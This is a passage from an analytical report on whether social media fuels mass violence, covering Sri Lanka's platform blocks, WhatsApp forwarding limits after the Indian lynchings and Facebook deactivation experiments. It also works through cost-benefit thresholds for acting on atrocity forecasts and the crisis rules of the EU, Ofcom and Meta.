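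The riots ended within days, but nobody can tell how much the block contributed, because the troops and the curfew came at almost the same time. The block also covered the whole country, so no district kept Facebook for comparison.

Sri Lanka's government blocked social media again on 21 April 2019, hours after Islamist suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in churches and hotels. It lifted the block nine days later, then restored it in mid-May when anti-Muslim riots broke out in the north-west. The April block may have held back reprisals while it lasted, or it may have made no difference and the riots had their own local triggers. Many Sri Lankans got round the blocks with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and anyone determined to organise an attack had more reason than most to install one.

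Defenders of the blocks pointed out that Facebook had been slow to remove incitement in Sinhala, which left the government with few other ways to stop it. Digital rights groups objected that the 2019 block also cut people off from relatives and reliable news after the bombings. Both points are fair, and the evidence on violence is too limited to settle the argument. Researchers could learn more by checking, as Fertig did in Myanmar, whether violence fell further in districts where more people had used the blocked platforms.

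### Forwarding limits after the Indian lynchings

In the spring and summer of 2018, mobs in India killed strangers after WhatsApp rumours led them to suspect the victims of kidnapping children. Five people died in one attack in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra. The Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* notes that the authorities kept no official tally. IndiaSpend, a data journalism site, counted 33 deaths in 69 incidents between January 2017 and July 2018.

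WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, so it can't check the content of rumours, but it can limit how easily people forward them. In July 2018, it began testing a limit of five chats at a time in India, where people forward more than anywhere else, and removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. In January 2019, WhatsApp announced in *More changes to forwarding* that the five-chat limit would apply worldwide. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times.

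As with reshares on Facebook, whether a limit stops a rumour depends on how many new readers each reader creates:

new readers per reader = share who forward it × chats they each send it to × new readers in each chat

The rumour grows with each round of forwarding if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each chat adds 20 new readers and that everyone who forwards the message uses the full allowance once.

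| Share of readers who forward the message | Limit of 20 chats | Limit of 5 chats | Limit of 1 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an ordinary rumour) | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% (a very alarming rumour) | 40 | 10 | 2 |

Forwarding limits stop ordinary rumours, but even under the strictest limit, an alarming rumour doubles with every round of forwarding. Alarming rumours are also more likely to get someone killed.

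de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, reached a similar conclusion with real networks. They joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked any two groups that shared a member. Then they simulated a false message spreading from one random user, as epidemiologists simulate a disease. Limits on forwarding slowed the message roughly tenfold, and by up to a hundredfold compared with the 256 chats that WhatsApp originally allowed. They did not stop highly viral messages.

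In the simulation for India, which limited forwarding to five chats and used the timing of real posts, a message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, which would leave police very little time. That figure is probably too high for ordinary WhatsApp use, because the Indian groups contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting, and private family groups may be slower. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggested that WhatsApp could temporarily switch off forwarding for suspect users and messages, especially around elections.

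WhatsApp's own figures are more encouraging. A spokesperson said forwarding fell by 25% during the trial (Swarajya, *WhatsApp will now restrict number of forwards to five globally*). After the one-chat limit, the company reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Jakarta Post, *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops*, 2020).

Outsiders can't check either figure, and the 70% may overstate the fall in what people saw. Poynter (2018) reported that some Brazilians were saving images to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. A copy sent this way would not be counted, even though somebody still received it.

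Organised groups can also get around forwarding limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, in India's 2019 election, party volunteers called "WhatsApp pramukhs" ran groups for each polling area and relayed messages from a state office, reaching tens of millions of people within hours. The five-chat limit was already in force. With enough volunteers, nobody needs to forward a message to more than a few chats, so the limits probably slow a spontaneous rumour more than a planned campaign.

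Forwarding limits seem to have little effect on ordinary users. In chats that Indian and Brazilian volunteers donated to *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), only about 1% of content had been forwarded many times. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) found that harmful messages in Indian group chats spread wider and passed through longer chains than normal ones, so a limit on long chains should affect them most. However, harmful messages were still travelling further than normal ones after WhatsApp had introduced both limits. Some useful messages travel the same way, such as warnings that soldiers are coming or corrections of rumours.

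### Why the effect on killings is unknown

WhatsApp introduced its limit across India at once, so there was no state without it for comparison. Police were also arresting suspects and warning people about kidnapping hoaxes. The limit came just after a peak in killings, so killings were likely to fall anyway.

Even with a good comparison, the limit's effect would have been hard to detect from so few cases. If the limit had prevented a quarter of mob attacks, IndiaSpend's count would have fallen from 69 incidents to about 52 over a second period of the same length. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, and large chance differences are more likely because lynchings cluster when a single rumour spreads.

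The limits also don't address why people forward such messages. Researchers at the London School of Economics studied WhatsApp and mob violence in India with a grant from WhatsApp, and their report counted more than a hundred lynchings since 2015. According to BOOM's *Prejudice leads to more misinformation than low tech literacy*, the researchers found that prejudice and ideology drove mass forwarding more than ignorance of technology did. Someone who forwards a rumour out of conviction will probably put up with a few extra taps.

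The evidence supports forwarding limits as an easy way to slow messages down, which could give police and fact-checkers some of the time they lacked in Southport and Ujjain. Whether the limits have saved any lives is unknown.

### Leaving Facebook in a divided society

If social media make groups hate each other, people who leave should become more tolerant. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, 2021) tested this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements and asked a random half to deactivate their accounts from 7 to 14 July 2019, a week that includes the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when arguments about the war are most intense. They collected final surveys from 353 people.

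People who left Facebook had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The researchers had predicted the opposite. People who left were also less anxious and knew less about the news.

To look for an explanation, Asimovic and colleagues used census data to divide participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook worsened people's regard for other groups in the less mixed towns and had no effect in the more mixed ones. People who left had spent more time with friends and family, and in a town where nearly everyone belongs to the same group, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from other groups. The most popular news pages on Facebook that week mostly emphasised divisions, so conciliatory news coverage is unlikely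 to explain the result.

This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers thought of the town comparison after seeing the main result, and a town's census figures only roughly indicate whom a person meets. The 95% interval for the main effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.45, so the true effect could be very small. More people dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook, and Bosnians who use Facebook to spread hatred were unlikely to volunteer for a study by an American university.

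The same team repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and found no detectable overall effect on attitudes (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023, *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). The effect of deactivation again varied with how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among participants from 2021. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that deactivation had almost no effect on how people felt about citizens of North African and other African background.

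WhatsApp matters more than Facebook for rumours in much of the world, but few people can give it up completely. Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, paid people in Brazil, India and South Africa to use it for only a few minutes a day, or to avoid its photos, videos and audio, for the four weeks before an election. The final sample was 2,220 people, including 653 in India. Cutting back reduced people's exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussions, but also to political news. It did not meaningfully change their attitudes, including those towards other ethnic and religious groups. An earlier experiment in Brazil by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, had much the same result.

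These experiments are evidence against telling people to leave social media to reduce hostility between groups. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a whole society left because, as in the feed experiments, everyone else carried on as before. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) makes this objection to studies of American teenagers. None of the experiments measured violence, and a few weeks without an app may be too short to undo years of exposure.

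A larger test is under way. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with data collection running through 2026. They will measure attitudes between groups and compare countries by income, inequality and democracy. The study could show whether the Bosnian result was a fluke, but not what happens when a government blocks a platform for everyone.

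## Deciding when a forecast justifies action

Nobody has shown that a new ranking, a forwarding limit or a shutdown prevents killings. Anyone deciding whether to use one must weigh an uncertain benefit against a usually small risk. The decision can be very different for hiring a few moderators than for cutting off a country's internet.

### Adding a speech alarm

Countries that the Early Warning Project flags have about a 5% chance of a new mass killing over two years, or odds of 5 to 95. Suppose that monitors of dangerous speech in a flagged country raise an alarm, and that such alarms are three times as likely when a mass killing follows as when none does. The odds then rise to 15 to 95, a chance of about 14%.

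The ratio of 3 is an assumption, because no study has measured it for speech before mass killings. In Kenya, the most dangerous posts rose by more than half around an election that stayed largely peaceful.

Out of 1,000 two-year forecasts for flagged countries, 50 would be followed by a mass killing. A ratio of 3 could mean that the alarm sounds in 30 of those 50 cases (60%) and in 190 of the 950 cases without a mass killing (20%). A mass killing would then follow 30 of the 220 alarms. In the 780 cases with no alarm, the risk falls to 2.6%, but those cases still include 20 of the 50 mass killings.

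The 14% also depends on the alarm adding information that the model lacks. Repressive governments score highly in the model and often spread hateful speech too, so the alarm may sound in many flagged countries whether or not a killing is coming. Suppose it sounds in 40% of peaceful flagged countries and 14% of peaceful unflagged ones. The rate across all peaceful countries is still about 20%, so a researcher who tested the alarm worldwide would still report a ratio of 3. Among flagged countries alone, the ratio is only 1.5, and the alarm raises the risk from 5% to about 7%. Monitors could create this overlap by looking harder for hate speech in flagged countries.

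| Starting risk over two years | Ratio 1 (no new information) | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged country, 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Flagged country, 5% | 5% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 29.6% |
| India's 2025–26 estimate, 7.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 19.6% | 39.3% |

Even a fairly good alarm in an unflagged country leaves the risk there below that of a flagged country with no alarm.

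About 38 countries are flagged at any time. With a ratio of 3 and independent signals, the alarm would go off in about eight of them, and one of those eight would go on to have a mass killing. But a typical two-year window has 2.7 new mass killings, so a company that waited for both signals would miss more than half of them. This is a reason to make modest preparations in all 38 countries and larger ones in the eight.

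The ranking's staff recommend something similar. In *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*, Landau calls the results a starting point for further analysis and notes that "high" risk is relative, since the top country in the 2023–24 list had an estimate of only 6.5%. Landau suggests asking what might spark large-scale violence in a high-ranking country, and considers several years near the top a stronger reason for attention than a single year.

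### How high the risk has to be

Acting on a forecast makes sense when the expected benefit is larger than the harm of acting, which people bear whether or not violence was coming:

minimum risk = harm of acting ÷ harm prevented if violence is coming

Some preparations cost very little. Based on estimates in *Crisis response protocol* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator Ofcom, writing a plan and training a response team would cost a large service between £7,200 and £21,000. Reviewing the response after a crisis would cost another £7,000 to £25,000.

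These estimates assume that a platform has enough moderators and can move them to the crisis. In Ethiopia, Facebook had few moderators to move. A realistic budget for a flagged country has to include reviewers who read the local languages, a classifier tested on local posts, and staff who respond to local groups.

Suppose all that costs $1 million a year, or $2 million over the two-year forecast. The table below uses a value of $1 million per death, which is low by the standards of American regulators, and a mass killing of 1,000 people, the smallest that meets the definition. The figures for harms and benefits are all invented.

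| Step | Harm of acting | Deaths prevented if a killing is coming | Minimum risk | Risk with a flag | Risk with a flag and an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, classifier and local contacts for two years | 2 | 50 | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| Fewer reshares for two years | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% | 5% | 14% |
| Fewer reshares, if slower warnings also cost four lives | 4.5 | 20 | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |
| Internet shutdown for one week | 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
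| Internet shutdown for two years | 208 | 100 | no risk is high enough | 5% | 14% |

On these figures, a flag alone justifies the reviewers and the reshare limit. The least certain figure is the estimate that reviewers would prevent 50 deaths. If they prevented only ten, the minimum risk that justifies them would be 20%, and even a flag and an alarm together would not indicate a risk that high. But even if no mass killing was coming, reviewers would cover their cost on the same accounting if they prevented two murders like that of Meareg Amare in two years. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, Facebook could also move the reviewers to another country or cancel the reshare limit in an afternoon.

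The shutdown is not justified even if, as the table assumes, it prevents a tenth of the deaths. That assumption is generous, since Fertig found no fall in attacks on civilians when Myanmar's army cut off mobile data. A one-week shutdown is hard to time, because a 5% risk spread evenly over two years is about 0.05% in any one week, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it to only 0.14%. A government that shut down the internet on each such alarm would do so about 700 times for every mass killing that began in the chosen week. To reach the 2% minimum, the alarm would need a likelihood ratio above 40 for that week. Staying offline for the whole two years would avoid the timing problem, but in the table it causes twice as many deaths as it prevents.

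The calculation is different for riots, because they are common and some can be tied to a date in advance. A public call to gather at a named mosque tonight, in a town where a demolition starts tomorrow, might well have a ratio above 40. Even that wouldn't by itself justify a shutdown, because posting police at the mosque and slowing message forwarding in the town would do less harm, and nobody has shown that a shutdown works better.

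### When false alarms do harm

Most alarms will be false, so small harms from responding to each one add up. The reshare limit in the table is an easy decision unless it also delays warnings that would have saved four people, in which case it is a bad one. Such delays could happen because a message that soldiers are on the road spreads through the same long chains of shares as a rumour. A company could reduce the harm by exempting posts from local rescue groups, but it would need to identify those groups before the crisis.

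Speech monitoring can also silence the people in danger. A classifier, or a tired moderator who doesn't know the area, could remove a villager's true warning of an attack because it matches the "accusation in a mirror" hallmark.

Governments are a larger worry, because in many flagged countries the state or its army is a likely perpetrator. Officials could cite a published alarm as grounds for blocking an opposition network or arresting people for their posts. If one published alarm in ten gave a government a pretext for a crackdown that killed 30 people, the average harm of acting would rise by 3 deaths, and the minimum risk that justifies hiring reviewers would rise from 4% to 10%. A flag alone would then no longer justify hiring them. But a company can hire reviewers without publishing an alarm, and share its concerns with local groups and UN investigators instead of the interior ministry.

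Ofcom recognised that platforms might remove lawful posts by mistake, including religious and political speech, if they put speed before accuracy in a crisis. It judged that this higher risk was probably acceptable, partly because real crises are rare. This reasoning works only if platforms rarely declare a crisis by mistake. A company that treated every flag with a 5% chance of being right as a crisis would be wrong nineteen times in twenty, and wrongful removals would be routine.

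### Who has to act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the broadest legal duties, which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the systemic risks from their design, algorithms and use, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also do so before launching features likely to change those risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, reviewed reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. It listed incitement to hate crimes and threats to public security among the most prominent risks. It also said that business models built on engagement may lead companies to make design choices that worsen systemic risks.

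The Act doesn't require anyone to use an atrocity forecast, and the duty concerns risks in the EU, so a platform can comply fully without considering its feed's effects in Ethiopia or Myanmar.

The Act also has a crisis mechanism, whose text is reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*. It lets the European Commission require a very large platform to assess whether its service significantly contributes to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, and then to limit that contribution. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the Board and once a crisis has occurred, so a forecast alone would not trigger the mechanism.

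The legal test is the right one because it depends on the platform's contribution, not just the amount of bad content, but it is hard to meet quickly. Economists needed years, and several chance outages, to estimate Facebook's contribution to attacks on refugees in Germany. A platform's engineers have better data and could at least report within days how many views of a false claim came from recommendations. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that in November 2025 the Commission was preparing a crisis protocol for major cases of information manipulation.

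The UK wrote its crisis rules because of the Southport riots. Ofcom told the government in October 2024 that it would consult on them (Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*) and published its decision on 9 June 2026. The next day it had to write to platforms about new unrest in Belfast, where a knife attack had led to racially motivated violence and arson attacks on homes, some of it apparently incited online (Xinhua's *UK regulator warns online platforms to tackle illegal content after Belfast unrest*). The rules came into force on 2 November 2026, more than two years after Southport (Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*).

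Under Ofcom's code, large platforms with a medium risk of harms such as hate and terrorism, and platforms of any size with a high risk, should keep a written crisis plan. Ofcom defines a crisis as an exceptional event that puts people in the UK in serious danger and either results from or causes a surge of illegal content or content harmful to children. Each platform decides for itself whether a crisis is happening or likely. The plan is a recommendation, but a platform that follows the code counts as having met the legal duties it covers.

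Ofcom suggests signs that a platform could watch, such as information from police, charities and other platforms, news reports, user complaints and a rise in posts that break the rules. It doesn't include atrocity forecasts, which is sensible for the UK because a national forecast of mass killing would be almost no help in predicting riots in English towns. The rules could miss some triggers because Ofcom declined to cover false information that is neither illegal nor harmful to children. An invented name, for example, might not count until people used it to stir up hatred.

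The UK rules would also work badly in high-risk countries. Under them, large platforms should open a direct line to the police in a crisis, but in Myanmar the police were one of the forces attacking the Rohingya. Ofcom also treats a crisis as lasting at most 90 days, while the Early Warning Project's model tends to flag periods of about five years. A company can therefore use a structural forecast to decide where to prepare a crisis plan, but not when to activate it.

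Meta's 2022 crisis protocol applies worldwide. The Oversight Board found in 2025 that the company had been too slow to use it during the UK riots. Meta named the country a high-risk location on 6 August 2024, a week after a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta consults a published forecast when it uses the protocol, and the same is true of its older list of at-risk countries.

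In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which stopped that April. It also said its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations and that it would rely on user reports for the rest. That could weaken early warning in particular, because speech long before an attack tends to be coded, and automated systems would rarely flag it as severe. Relying on user reports is also riskiest in places like Ethiopia, where many users gave up before finishing a report.

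AI companies mostly regulate individual requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid using their models to incite violence. These bans apply equally in Norway and Sudan, so they don't depend on forecasts. A company could still use a forecast to decide where to test its models, for instance by checking whether they refuse to write incitement in Amharic or Burmese as reliably as in English. AI services that let users share content with one another may also fall under the UK crisis rules.

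Governments have promised early warning for longer than any of these companies have existed in their present form, but their commitments apply to states. The UN Secretary-General's April 2026 report, *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect*, encourages each country to appoint an official to coordinate atrocity prevention and compares early warning to public health programmes. The comparison fits because doctors follow a cheap screening test with a better one before they operate. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect wants governments to consider atrocity risks when they write rules for technology. For now, any platform that acts on the Early Warning Project's list does so voluntarily.

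### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the place flagged? | Was speech a warning? | Was a contribution shown? | Was an intervention tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | No ranking existed | Yes, but up to 17 months ahead | For radio, with its size disputed | No; the US decided against jamming |
| Kenya, 2013 | Known risk after 2007–08 | It rose, but little violence followed | Little violence to explain | Reforms, with no comparison |
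| Germany, 2015–17 | Hate crime, not mass killing | Heavy posting went with more attacks in high-use towns | Yes, about a tenth of attacks | Only by accident, through outages |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Yes, 3rd | Yes, but nobody counted it | Plausible, not measured | No; page removals came a year later |
| India's lynchings, 2017–18 | High in later rankings | Rumours came first, but so did many harmless ones | Plausible, not measured | Forwarding limits, for their effect on forwarding |
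| Ethiopia, 2020–22 | Yes, in Facebook's top tier | Yes, including one victim's neighbourhood | Likely in one murder, not measured for the war | Reshare limits, for their effect on content |
| Southport, 2024 | No | Yes, about a day ahead | Recommendations visible, effect on riots not measured | No |
| Jaramana, 2025 | Recent civil war | Yes, one or two days ahead | The clip probably set the timing; the role of feeds is unknown | No |
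| Ujjain, 2026 | India 4th, but for mass killing | Yes, less than a day ahead | Only in the police account | No |

The best evidence that a social network contributed to violence comes from Germany, where the risk of mass killing was very low. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, where forecasters or Facebook had recognized the danger, nobody measured how much the network contributed. Researchers have studied places with good records and random outages, which are rarely the places ranked at highest risk of mass killing.

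Companies could narrow this gap while they prepare. Few could hire reviewers and test classifiers in 38 countries at once, so most would have to work in stages. After dealing with the countries where a warning has already been raised, a company could choose the order of the rest at random. It could then compare countries that already have the new staff with those still waiting, looking at how far false reports spread and how long moderators take to act on an urgent complaint. It would have too few countries to measure lives saved, but it would learn whether the cheap steps slow false reports and speed up moderation, which might save lives.
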